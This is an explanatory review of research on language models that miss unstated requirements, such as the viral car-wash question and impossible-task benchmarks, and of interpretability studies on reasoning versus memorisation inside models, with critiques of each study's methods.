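The old error remains for other figures. The Kanizsa triangle is made of notched discs that seem to mark the corners of an undrawn triangle. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the triangle, but both models still reported one in at least 90 per cent of their answers. They also reported movement in altered versions of two patterns, though only the original patterns appear to move.

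But some human-like answers don't come from remembering a famous figure. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tests a much more obscure illusion, in which people misjudge where a line would lead if it continued. The four models chose the same wrong target as people do, though none could name the illusion.

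## Everyday questions with an unstated requirement

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). But he needed to drive, because the car had to be at the car wash.

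A model that answers "walk" is probably applying the usual advice to walk short distances. It can't be repeating the solution to a famous puzzle, because the question isn't an edited version of one.

Some people blamed the question, including one quoted in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge* who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The prompt doesn't say where the car is, but it offers driving as an option, which makes little sense unless the car is with the user.

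### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

The software company Opper soon ran a larger test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich gave each model the question with no other instructions and had it choose "drive" or "walk" and write a reason. Opper sells access to other companies' models. It also sells tools for adding context to prompts, which the article recommends to reduce such errors. The article offers the full data for download.

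On a single run, 11 of the 53 models correctly chose driving. Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times. Five chose driving every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 chose it at least once, and 33 never did.

The share of correct answers was almost the same with repetition, at 21 per cent on the single run and 20 per cent over the 530 later ones. Wunderlich writes that the results got worse, but being right ten times out of ten is a harder standard than being right once. Ten correct runs also don't prove that a model is perfect, since one that is right 75 per cent of the time would still get all ten right in about one of every 18 sets of ten runs.

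The survey company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5 per cent chose driving. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But each person answered only once, so the survey doesn't show whether most people always get it right or everyone sometimes slips. Careless clicking could explain some of the errors, but it could explain all of them only if 57 per cent of the participants had chosen at random.

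Some correct answers came with written reasons that had nothing to do with the car. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving and gave the reason that producing the food that fuels a walk pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It gave the same reason on the ten later runs but chose walking every time.

Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said the failures typically came from smaller models or those with "thinking" switched off. Opper's results only partly support this. Grok 4.1 answered correctly eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Sonar Reasoning Pro never got the answer right, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, always did.

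Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky said that the question no longer works as a test because models have learned it from Reddit. But most models got it wrong on a page that Opper later built for polling many models at once. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll of 50 models, 37 chose walking, the wrong answer. Another Opper poll let 35 models answer freely, and 22 recommended walking.

Answers from newer models also vary. In one Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 recommended driving, while GPT-5.5 argued for walking. In another, GPT-5.5 recommended driving and Claude Opus 4.7 recommended walking. The surrounding prompt also affects the answer. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct 100 per cent of the time with a short structured prompt, but 30 per cent of the time or less when longer instructions surrounded that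 prompt.

### Moving the car wash further away

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues varied the distance and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking at each distance, because a yes-or-no count can't show how much the distance and the unstated requirement each contribute to an answer.

They did this without letting the models write anything. After each prompt they added the word "Final:" at the start of the model's reply, then calculated how probable "walk" and "drive" were as the next word. The score is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

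score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A score of zero means the model is equally likely to answer walking or driving, and a positive score means walking is more likely. A score of 2.2 means walking is nine times as likely as driving, and a score of 13.8 means it is about a million times as likely. The score involves no random sampling, so it changes only when the prompt does.

Li and colleagues first tested six wordings of each of three errands at fixed distances: a car wash 100 metres away, a petrol station at 50 metres and a tyre shop at 80. Six of the seven models favoured walking in every wording of the car-wash question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. Across all three errands, those six together got 9 of 108 prompts right. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, got 16 of 18 right.

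The tyre shop is a doubtful example because the user has a flat tyre, and driving on it could damage the wheel. Li and colleagues count driving as the correct answer, but elsewhere in the same paper they list driving on a flat tyre as something an unstated requirement rules out.

Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the prompts. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. But the size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement. For Qwen3.5-27B, the distance mattered nine times as much as the goal when the new phrases contradicted the old ones, but only 1.2 times as much when the new phrases were vague. They therefore rely on a different experiment, the distance sweep.

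The sweep covered 14 distances to the car wash, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is the right answer at every distance. The control was a trip for coffee over the same distances, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving makes sense if it is far.

If the need to have the car there governs a model's answer, the model should favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Its curve should be flat and below zero, whatever it says about coffee. If the model instead weighs that need against the distance, the two curves should be related like this:

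car-wash score at a distance ≈ coffee score at that distance + a fixed shift

The car-wash curve would then fall with distance as the coffee curve does, but from a lower starting point. Li and colleagues found this second pattern in all seven models.

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Average shift | First favours driving for coffee | First favours driving to the car wash |
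|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

The unstated requirement affects the answer. Qwen3-4B favours walking for coffee at distances up to 5 kilometres, but favours walking to a car wash only up to 800 metres. The effect is too small to overcome the model's strong preference for walking short distances.

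Li and colleagues support their conclusion with the correlation between each pair of curves, which ranges from 0.80 to 0.97 for the car wash. This evidence is weaker than it looks because correlation doesn't depend on how steep the curves are. A car-wash curve that fell only from −8 to −9 could correlate perfectly with a steep coffee curve, even though the model would recommend driving at every distance. The last column of the table is better evidence because it shows that six of the car-wash curves start above zero and cross it only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

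The shift is also only roughly constant. For Qwen3-8B, it is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9 over all distances. The requirement therefore has a larger effect at some distances than at others, though at 10 metres the effect is still too small for Qwen3-8B to give the right answer.

### The model that answered correctly

GPT-OSS-120B is the only model that favours driving to the car wash at every distance, but this may not mean it understood the question. The requirement lowers its score by 2.5 on average, a quarter of the shift in Qwen3-4B, which gets the question wrong.

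GPT-OSS-120B differs from the other models in its answer about coffee. Even when the shop is 10 metres away, the odds of it answering "walk" rather than "drive" are only about 2.5 to 1, so a small shift is enough to make "drive" the more likely answer. Its car-wash curve still falls with distance, as the other models' curves do.

GPT-OSS-120B's success also did not hold reliably across versions of the question. When the errand was the tyre shop, the average shift was only −0.5, and the model favoured walking at the shortest distances. In Wunderlich's test, it recommended driving to the car wash in one run out of ten when it had to give a reason as well as an answer. The distance, wording and format all differed between the two tests, so it is unclear which difference changed the answer.

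The models had to answer immediately, so the sweep does not test how they would have answered after a chain of thought. It also covers only small and medium-sized open models and the larger GPT-OSS-120B, not the leading commercial models.

A model can treat a requirement as one consideration among several and still choose correctly. In two further sweeps on six of the models, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not provide the service, and the distance someone would have to carry a large purchase home. The curves again resembled their controls, but the shift was large enough that five of the six models chose correctly at every price and four did at every distance.

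Two other sweeps did not work. One varied how much time a person would save by moving a 400 to 600 lb object alone, but no model's control answers changed with the time saved. The other gave a petrol station increasingly car-related names and asked about repairing a tyre. By the end of the scale, the station had a "full-service" car care centre, which may well repair tyres.

### Requirements that models miss most often

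Li and colleagues next tested a wider range of errands with the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. In 142 of them, an unstated requirement rules out a tempting answer. The others include rewrites without the requirement, versions with stronger or weaker cues, and ordinary questions as controls. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times in their own words, and Qwen3-32B marked the answers. Two people re-marked 300 of the answers and agreed with Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of the time.

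The models averaged 84 per cent on the 142 main questions, but scored much lower when the requirement was for an object to be at the destination.

| Unstated requirement | Example of the problem | All 14 models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object must be at the destination | The car is not at the car wash | 61.5% | 80.6% | 60.6% | 29.4% |
| The method must be able to do the job | A person can't carry a sofa home | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 79.4% |
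| A precondition must hold | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 95.9% |
| The place must offer the service | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% | 82.4% | 81.1% | 92.6% |
| A step or opening time must fit | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 82.9% | 74.2% | 84.6% |

Questions with an unstated requirement about where an object must be were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-OSS-120B, which had appeared to succeed in the distance sweep, got only 32 per cent of these questions right. Claude Opus 4.6 had been right in all ten of Wunderlich's runs but still missed about a fifth of these questions, so answering the famous question correctly doesn't guarantee correct answers about similar errands.

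Some of the difficulty of these questions may come from the short distance rather than from having to keep track of the car. In HOB, the requirement about the object's location appears only with temptations to choose what is near or what is quick, and nearness is the hardest temptation overall. Accuracy was 74 per cent for nearness, against 83 to 91 per cent for the other temptations.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of each of 19 questions. Average accuracy rose from 70 per cent with the strongest temptation to 76 per cent with a medium one and 84 per cent with the weakest, which fits the sweeps. However, the example they print has two problems. In the version with the weakest temptation, the car wash is two miles away, so most people would drive there whatever their reason for going. None of the three versions mentions washing a car, so someone asking whether to walk to a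 car wash 50 metres from home might only want to buy something there, such as an air freshener.

False alarms were also common. On the rewrites that removed the requirement, 11 of the 14 models did worse than on the main questions, and the average score was 74 per cent. Many of these rewrites changed much more than the requirement, so Li and colleagues then built CORE-100, the set of matched pairs used for the selectivity scores given earlier.

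In CORE-100, models still made errors about where an object must be. GPT-5.4 answered these questions correctly 47 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. When the errand was to have new tyres fitted across the street, the ten models recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time on average.

### Impossible tasks that look like calculations

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks that nobody could carry out, whereas the person in the car wash question can drive there. The paper's benchmark, SaliTrap, appeared in July and consists of 1,145 such tasks, to which the researchers added prices, distances and times that invite a calculation.

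One task is to work out how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kg of sand over 120 metres in a funnel, what the trips cost in total, and how to staff the job so that it is done within an hour. Each load can be at most 8 kg, and the funnel's outlet must stay open. The right response is that the sand would run out of the funnel. The prompt also includes the worker's pace, a stride length and a charge of 8 yuan per trip, and a calculation that overlooks the open outlet gives 38 trips, 304 yuan and four workers.

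The table shows the four types of task and how often the two best models avoided the trap, meaning they pointed out the impossibility and did not go on to do the task.

| Type of problem | Tasks | Example | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool lacks a needed property | 195 | Carrying water in a slotted spoon | 30.3% | 52.8% |
| The surroundings stop the tool working | 164 | Using a lighter 50 metres under water | 45.7% | 39.0% |
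| Time or the body doesn't work that way | 301 | Buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain | 62.5% | 42.9% |
| The rules don't accept a substitute | 485 | Paying with a photograph of banknotes | 63.1% | 46.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest overall, at 54.8 per cent. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30 per cent, and the lowest, MiniMax M2.7, scored 8.8 per cent.

These scores are low partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns attempting the drafts. If the model noticed the problem in a naturally worded draft, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the draft to hide it better. Only drafts that made a strong model fail could enter the benchmark, and most of those failures had to recur in five repeat attempts. Wu and colleagues accept that the results don't estimate how often models make such errors in everyday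 use.

The selection also makes the ranking hard to interpret, because four of the 12 models were used to help select the tasks, which should have lowered their scores relative to the other eight. Two of the four, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still came first and second, so their lead over those eight may be larger than it appears.

Some tasks are also less natural than a question about a car wash. In one, an expedition needs a navigation plan for an area with a magnetic field of 15,000 gauss. The field is about as strong as a hospital MRI scanner's but extends for 2 kilometres. The intended answer is that a compass won't work there.

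SaliTrap's results for tools also differ from HOB's. In HOB, models answered 91 per cent of questions correctly when the chosen method could not do the job. The closest type in SaliTrap, a tool that lacks a needed property, was the hardest for most models. The sofa in HOB is an obvious obstacle, while SaliTrap's questions went through rounds of rewriting to make the obstacle easy to overlook. The scores therefore depend as much on how the researchers wrote the questions as on the kind of requirement.

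Wu and colleagues found that, within all four types, models avoided traps less often in tasks that contained more numbers. They suggest that each extra number draws the model further into calculation. But they compared different tasks rather than adding numbers to the same task, so the tasks with more numbers may have been harder in other ways.

Every task in SaliTrap is impossible. A model that labeled every task impossible and gave a plausible reason would score very well, so the scores measure how often models miss a trap but not how often they wrongly label a possible task impossible.

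### Noticing the problem and carrying on

A model sometimes identifies the requirement and still gives the wrong answer. In its answer to Wunderlich, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the user had to take the car through an automatic wash, but then chose walking. Wu and colleagues reprint an answer in which a model calls the car-wash question "trickier than it sounds" and then also recommends walking.

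Wu and colleagues counted such cases by having a language model sort every answer to the SaliTrap tasks. The main categories were answers that avoided the trap, those that mentioned the problem early but did the task anyway, those that mentioned it only after starting on the numbers, and those that never mentioned it.

GLM-5.1 reportedly complied 86 per cent of the time after recognising the trap, and Kimi K2 82 per cent. These figures are misleading because they leave out every answer in which the model recognised the trap and declined the task. They cover only the failures that showed some awareness of the problem, and give the share of those in which the model noticed it early.

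Adding the successful answers back in gives a fairer comparison. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed early, did the task anyway | Noticed early, in total | Share of early noticers that did the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 68.3% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 67.2% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 50.6% | 45% |
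| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 71.1% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 66.3% | 64% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 39.9% | 40% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 32.6% | 73% |

(The paper's rates for answers that never raised the problem are not used here. For 11 of the 12 models they leave almost no room for answers that noticed it late, so they probably include those answers.)

GLM-5.1 noticed the problem early slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 but avoided only half as many traps, so the difference between them lies in what they did after noticing it. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 avoided about the same number of traps, but mostly for different reasons, because DeepSeek R1 noticed far fewer.

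Pointing out the problem and then doing the task can be a reasonable response. In one SaliTrap example, a user wants to pay for 280 yuan of groceries with tokens from an amusement park, and the shop takes 30 yuan off purchases of 200 yuan or more. A helpful assistant might say that the shop won't accept the tokens and add that the groceries will cost 250 yuan in cash. The marker could count that as giving in to the trap, depending on how much the assistant calculated. Yang and Wang's impossible mechanics problems raised the same difficulty, because some models stated the flaw and then solved a corrected version.

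Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models knew the relevant facts. They took the answers in which four models had noticed the problem early but done the task anyway, and asked again in three ways. One prompt warned that the task might be impossible, another said it contained a trap, and the third asked only about the underlying fact, such as whether an open funnel can carry sand. The models answered the factual question correctly in 90 to 97 per cent of cases. The first prompt was enough to correct GLM-5.1's answer in 99 per cent of cases, but Claude Opus 4.6's in only 60 per cent.

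Wu and colleagues conclude that the calculations suppress knowledge that the models have. That is unsurprising for these cases, because the models had already shown the knowledge in their first answers. It would have been more informative to test the answers that never mentioned the problem, where the model might not have known that the task was impossible. Wunderlich's results offer a little evidence on this point, because models such as GPT-5 gave the right reason on some runs but not others, so they could not have lacked the fact altogether.

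The gap may be narrowing in the newest models. *HEARSAYBENCH* (October 2026) gave 15 models 400 scenarios about human rights in everyday life. An AI judge scored how well each model read the situation and how well it reasoned about what the situation allowed. All 15 did better at reading the situation, by 24 per cent on average, but the gap for GPT-6.1-sol was only 5 per cent. The judge used a separate scale for each skill, so stricter marking on one of them could account for part of the gap, but it is less likely to explain why the gap varies so much between models.

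A model's answer is only indirect evidence of what the model represents internally, because it may use a fact without mentioning it or represent a fact without using it. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) could usually tell from the activations of two open models whether the unstated requirement applied, even though the models did not always act on it.

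## Signals inside the model

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers can record these numbers, known as activations, and train a probe to check whether they contain particular information. To find out whether the model uses that information, they have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

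### A direction for reasoning and memory

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, proposed that one direction in the residual stream governs the balance between recall and working out. To find it, they recorded the activations at the last token of two kinds of question. Some needed reasoning, such as the value of (5+2)*3, and others needed memory, such as the capital of the USA. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

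r = average h for reasoning questions − average h for memory questions

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, so each layer has its own r. A new prompt gets a score from its projection onto this direction, where |r| is the length of r:

score = (h · r) ÷ |r|

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for reasoning questions and (1, 2) for memory questions. Then r, the reasoning average minus the memory average, is (2, −1). The reasoning average scores 2.2 and the memory average scores 0. A new prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 1.3, slightly closer to the reasoning average. For real models, the same calculation uses thousands of numbers.

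Hong and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, each with and without training to follow instructions. Their reasoning questions came from GSM8K, a multilingual version of it, and part of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The memory questions came from the trivia dataset PopQA, a Chinese humanities exam and the rest of MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each MMLU-Pro question needed, from 0 to 1, and questions rated above 0.5 went into the reasoning group.

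In the middle layers, the same direction separated the two groups across subjects, languages and question formats. Programming tasks, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary. The scores of MMLU-Pro questions also followed GPT-4o's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B, where 1 would mean the same order. However, the researchers had used the same ratings to sort the MMLU-Pro questions into the two groups, so some of that correlation comes from how they built the direction.

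### Pushing a model along the direction

Adding a multiple of r to the activations pushes a prompt towards the reasoning side, and subtracting one pushes it towards the memory side. Researchers can also remove the direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along r. In the two-number example, this turns (2, 1) into (0.8, 1.6), which scores zero.

Hong and colleagues pushed reasoning questions towards reasoning and memory questions towards memory. The table gives accuracy before and after.

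| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory part | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 41.1% → 48.3% | 33.4% → 35.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 37.5% → 50.1% | 29.2% → 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 43.6% | 30.1% → 30.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.4% → 25.0% | 19.2% → 20.1% |

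The large gains are all on MMLU-Pro, while those on GSM8K and PopQA average less than 2 points. The researchers also tuned the size of the push on separate questions. Because they could choose a very small push, a loss was unlikely even for a direction that does little. They compared the steered models with unsteered ones, not with models pushed in random directions.

In a further test, the researchers took 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and whose scores disagreed with GPT-4o's ratings. Pushing each question to the side that matched its rating corrected 21 per cent of the answers. But since every answer was wrong to begin with, almost any intervention that changed the answers would have corrected a few.

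One of these questions shows that recall can work better than reasoning. A sound wave travels at speed v, and the model has to say how fast a wave with four times the frequency travels. Llama 3 8B answered v/4 when it reasoned. When pushed towards recall, it answered v, which is correct because the speed of sound in air does not depend on frequency.

Hong and colleagues came closest to testing variants when they compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, a version with new names and numbers. Pushing the models towards memory lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where a slight push even improved it. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could answer some of it from memory. But the new questions also contain larger numbers, so any disturbance might lower accuracy more on them. The original method also still works on the new questions, so the test can't show what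 happens when that method fails.

### Vocabulary, length and other differences

Mathematics problems need different reasoning from trivia questions, but they also tend to be longer and use different words. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured the extent of such differences using Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters. In a first comparison, prompt length alone distinguished mathematics from trivia about 96 per cent of the time. Nabi then assembled 200 mathematics questions and 200 trivia questions with a similar spread of lengths.

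| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length of the prompt | 65% |
| Words in the prompt | 96% |
| Position along the direction | 99.75% |

The direction beat the classifier that saw only words by about 15 questions out of 400, so nearly all of its success could come from vocabulary. Hong and colleagues partly address this, since their direction also worked across languages and within a single exam. That makes particular words a less likely explanation, but reasoning questions in any language may still differ in other ways, for example by containing more numbers.

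Nabi also checked whether the direction stays the same when a model changes, by recomputing it in a public version of Qwen3-0.6B that had been trained further with reinforcement learning. The cosine between the original and new directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles) averaged 0.45 across the layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network. The new direction still separated the groups with 99.5 per cent accuracy.

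A direction measured in one version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to the next. But the old direction might still have worked fairly well, since Nabi reports accuracy only for the new one. These results come from one tiny model, and Nabi did not alter any activations to test whether the direction affects answers.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a larger model, Qwen3-14B. The researchers' probe distinguished three types of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy, but each type came from a different collection of questions. Once they removed the effects of the collection, the number of options and the length of the response, the probe did no better than chance.

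That fall was almost inevitable, because when each type has its own collection, removing everything that identifies the collection also removes everything that identifies the type. The test shows that this design can't separate reasoning from format, but it doesn't show that the model represents only format. In the more informative steering experiment, five of 20 random directions restored accuracy at least as well as the supposed reasoning direction.

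Hong and colleagues and Nabi both separate mathematics from trivia, but neither separates original puzzles from their variants. They would probably group the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle with the question about two chickens, since both ask for a plan to cross a river. A model could represent both as reasoning questions and still answer the chicken question by reciting the seven crossings from the original puzzle.

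### Stored answers

Comparing memorised and unmemorised questions from the same test gets closer to the problem. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026; not the RoR-Bench team) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. This model improves on some public mathematics tests even when reinforcement learning rewards it at random or for wrong answers. A likely reason is that it had already seen the test answers, and the extra training made them easier to retrieve.

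The researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. They traced the retrieval of leaked answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. Restoring the earlier weights in part of those layers reduced accuracy on leaked questions from the MATH-500 test from 98 to 86 per cent, but hardly changed accuracy on a comparison group.

However, the earlier model scored 78 per cent on these leaked questions, although by definition it should have failed them. It had probably missed some of them through bad luck the first time, and a model can get such questions right on a later attempt without retrieving a stored answer.

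Yan and colleagues also tried suppressing the memory-related neurons only when a probe at layer 19 gave the prompt a high score. The probe triggered suppression for 79 of 128 leaked questions, and accuracy on all 128 fell from 100 to 85 per cent. It triggered suppression for only 3 of 330 questions from four other collections, where accuracy barely changed. The probe may detect memorised questions, or it may partly detect the style of MATH-500. Testing altered versions of the leaked questions would help to settle this and show whether the model still retrieves the stored answer after an edit has made it wrong.

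A model can memorise an answer to a problem and still work the problem out. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small models from scratch on sums of two four-digit numbers, and gave 5 per cent of the training sums a wrong answer. For example, a model might learn that 3012 + 2473 is 7143 instead of 5485. It can reproduce such an answer only by memorising it.

About 4,000 steps into training, the models had learned to add and gave the correct sum even for the examples with wrong answers. They learned the wrong answers later.

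The correct sum was still in the activations. Du and colleagues converted each layer's activations into the answer the model would have given if it had stopped there, looking only at the first digit. At the second-to-last layer, that digit was correct for about half of the memorised sums and matched the memorised answer for about a tenth. At the last layer, it matched the memorised answer almost every time.

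A second task tested whether the memorised answer depends on this working out. The models learned facts about invented people, such as that Drew is Adam's mentor and has a crush on Helen, then answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Some training answers were again wrong. When the researchers erased the information about Drew from the activations, the models became worse at answering new questions and, to a lesser extent, at giving memorised answers, even though recalling a memorised wrong answer would not require identifying Drew. The components used for memorised answers also overlapped heavily with those used for working answers out.

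These results suggest that a model can recall an answer without switching off its reasoning. If large models work the same way, one that gives the old answer to an altered puzzle might still have done some of the reasoning the new puzzle requires. But the models tested had only four or eight layers, and they memorised exact questions with arbitrary answers. An altered puzzle, by contrast, is a new prompt that resembles a memorised one, and the memorised answer was correct for the original.

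Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, reached a different conclusion about Qwen2.5-7B. Disabling the parts they linked to recall lowered accuracy by 15 per cent on factual questions and 2 per cent on reasoning questions. Disabling the parts they linked to reasoning lowered accuracy by 3 per cent on factual questions and 14 per cent on reasoning questions.

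With 30 questions of each kind, a 15 per cent drop is at most four or five questions. It is also unclear where these parts are. The paper's text places recall mainly in early layers and reasoning in later ones, but its list of consistent results puts layers 1 and 2 under reasoning and layer 25 under recall. The recall and reasoning questions were again different kinds of question, so even a clean separation would not explain how a model treats a variant.

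### Irrelevant details in physics problems

Researchers can avoid some of these differences by editing one problem. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) did this in *Confidence Without Cause* with DECOY, a set of 155 families of physics problems. The four versions in each family differ only in a detail that can't affect the answer. A computer algebra program checked this for every family.

One family of problems asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 metres per second, which is 36 joules. The prompt also gives the area of the laboratory floor as 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly each time, but the probability it assigned to the correct answer was 2.8 times lower with the largest floor than with the smallest.

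The researchers measured sensitivity as the largest drop in the log-probability of the correct answer:

sensitivity = log p(answer, first version) − log p(answer, worst other version)

They called a family sensitive if the drop was at least 0.5, meaning the probability fell by a factor of 1.65 or more. They fixed this cut-off before training any probe. Half of the 140 families they labelled were sensitive in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 23 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

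Some problems seem to cause trouble for both models. Of the 32 families that were sensitive in Llama, 25 were also sensitive in the other model, whereas about 16 would be if the results were unrelated. Mishra and colleagues instead stress that only 25 families were sensitive in both. The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers close to the answer. In a problem where the answer was a torque of 6.928 newton metres, mentioning a separate torque of 6.9 cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of more than 20,000.

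A probe at layer 18 then predicted whether a family was sensitive in Qwen before the model had written anything. The researchers report its success as AUROC, the measure Gulati and Wunder used for their probes. AUROC is the chance that a random sensitive family scores higher than a random stable one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

| What the prediction used | AUROC |
|---|---|
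| Words in the prompt | 0.651 |
| Uncertainty in the model's next word | 0.727 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Probe trained to predict a correct answer | 0.766 |

The test used 70 sensitive and 65 stable families, giving 4,550 pairs of one sensitive and one stable family. An AUROC of 0.760 means the probe ranked about 3,460 of these pairs correctly. If the scores followed normal curves, the two groups' averages would be about one standard deviation apart, so any threshold would produce many errors. With false alarms limited to 10 per cent, the probe missed 71 per cent of the sensitive families.

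The probe also had no clear advantage over output uncertainty, which anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate. The difference was 0.033, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.141. A probe trained only to predict whether answers were correct did just as well (last row of the table), so sensitive problems may be the hard ones. Difficulty is probably not the whole explanation, because the researchers still got an AUROC of 0.738 after removing the part of the score that correctness could explain. When they tested the probe on areas of physics it had not seen, its result could have been due to chance.

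Mishra and colleagues next looked for the parts of Qwen that cause the effect. They focused on attention heads, components that move information from one token position to another, and tested 20 families that had shown large drops, all with an irrelevant quantity in the same units as the answer. Disabling four heads at layer 16 eliminated the drop, while random disturbances of the same size removed only 2 per cent of it. Accuracy on 40 other families went from 70 to 71 per cent when the heads were disabled, so the heads were not essential for answering in general.

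Disabling the four heads raised the model's confidence by 1.87 times the original drop, leaving it more confident with the distracting number than without it. One head accounted for nearly all of this increase. The same method had no reliable effect in Llama 3.1 8B or in a reasoning model based on DeepSeek R1, so the finding may not extend beyond Qwen.

In the DECOY problems, as in the question about Oliver's small kiwis, the model should ignore the added detail. To avoid a missed change, it has to use the detail that differs. A head that carries irrelevant numbers into the answer might also carry the one number that makes a variant different, so disabling it could cause the model to miss more changes.

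### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Models have an internal signal of familiarity in at least one setting. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for it in the Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a model's activations with a few active features from a large set. The researchers counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

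Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories, and the ones that did so best were in the middle layers.

These features also affected the answers. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature led it to invent facts about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

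Small edits to a famous name could be enough to trigger the "unknown" feature. It was active for "Michael Joordan", for a film called "20 Angry Men" and for a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". A one-word change can therefore register inside a model, and a model would need a similar signal to detect that a famous puzzle had been altered.

But an altered puzzle calls for a different response than an unknown name. The feature for unknown names leads the model to refuse, which is sensible when it has no facts to recall. With an altered puzzle, the model can recall plenty, but the solution it recalls no longer applies. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the mechanism may be specific to recalling facts.

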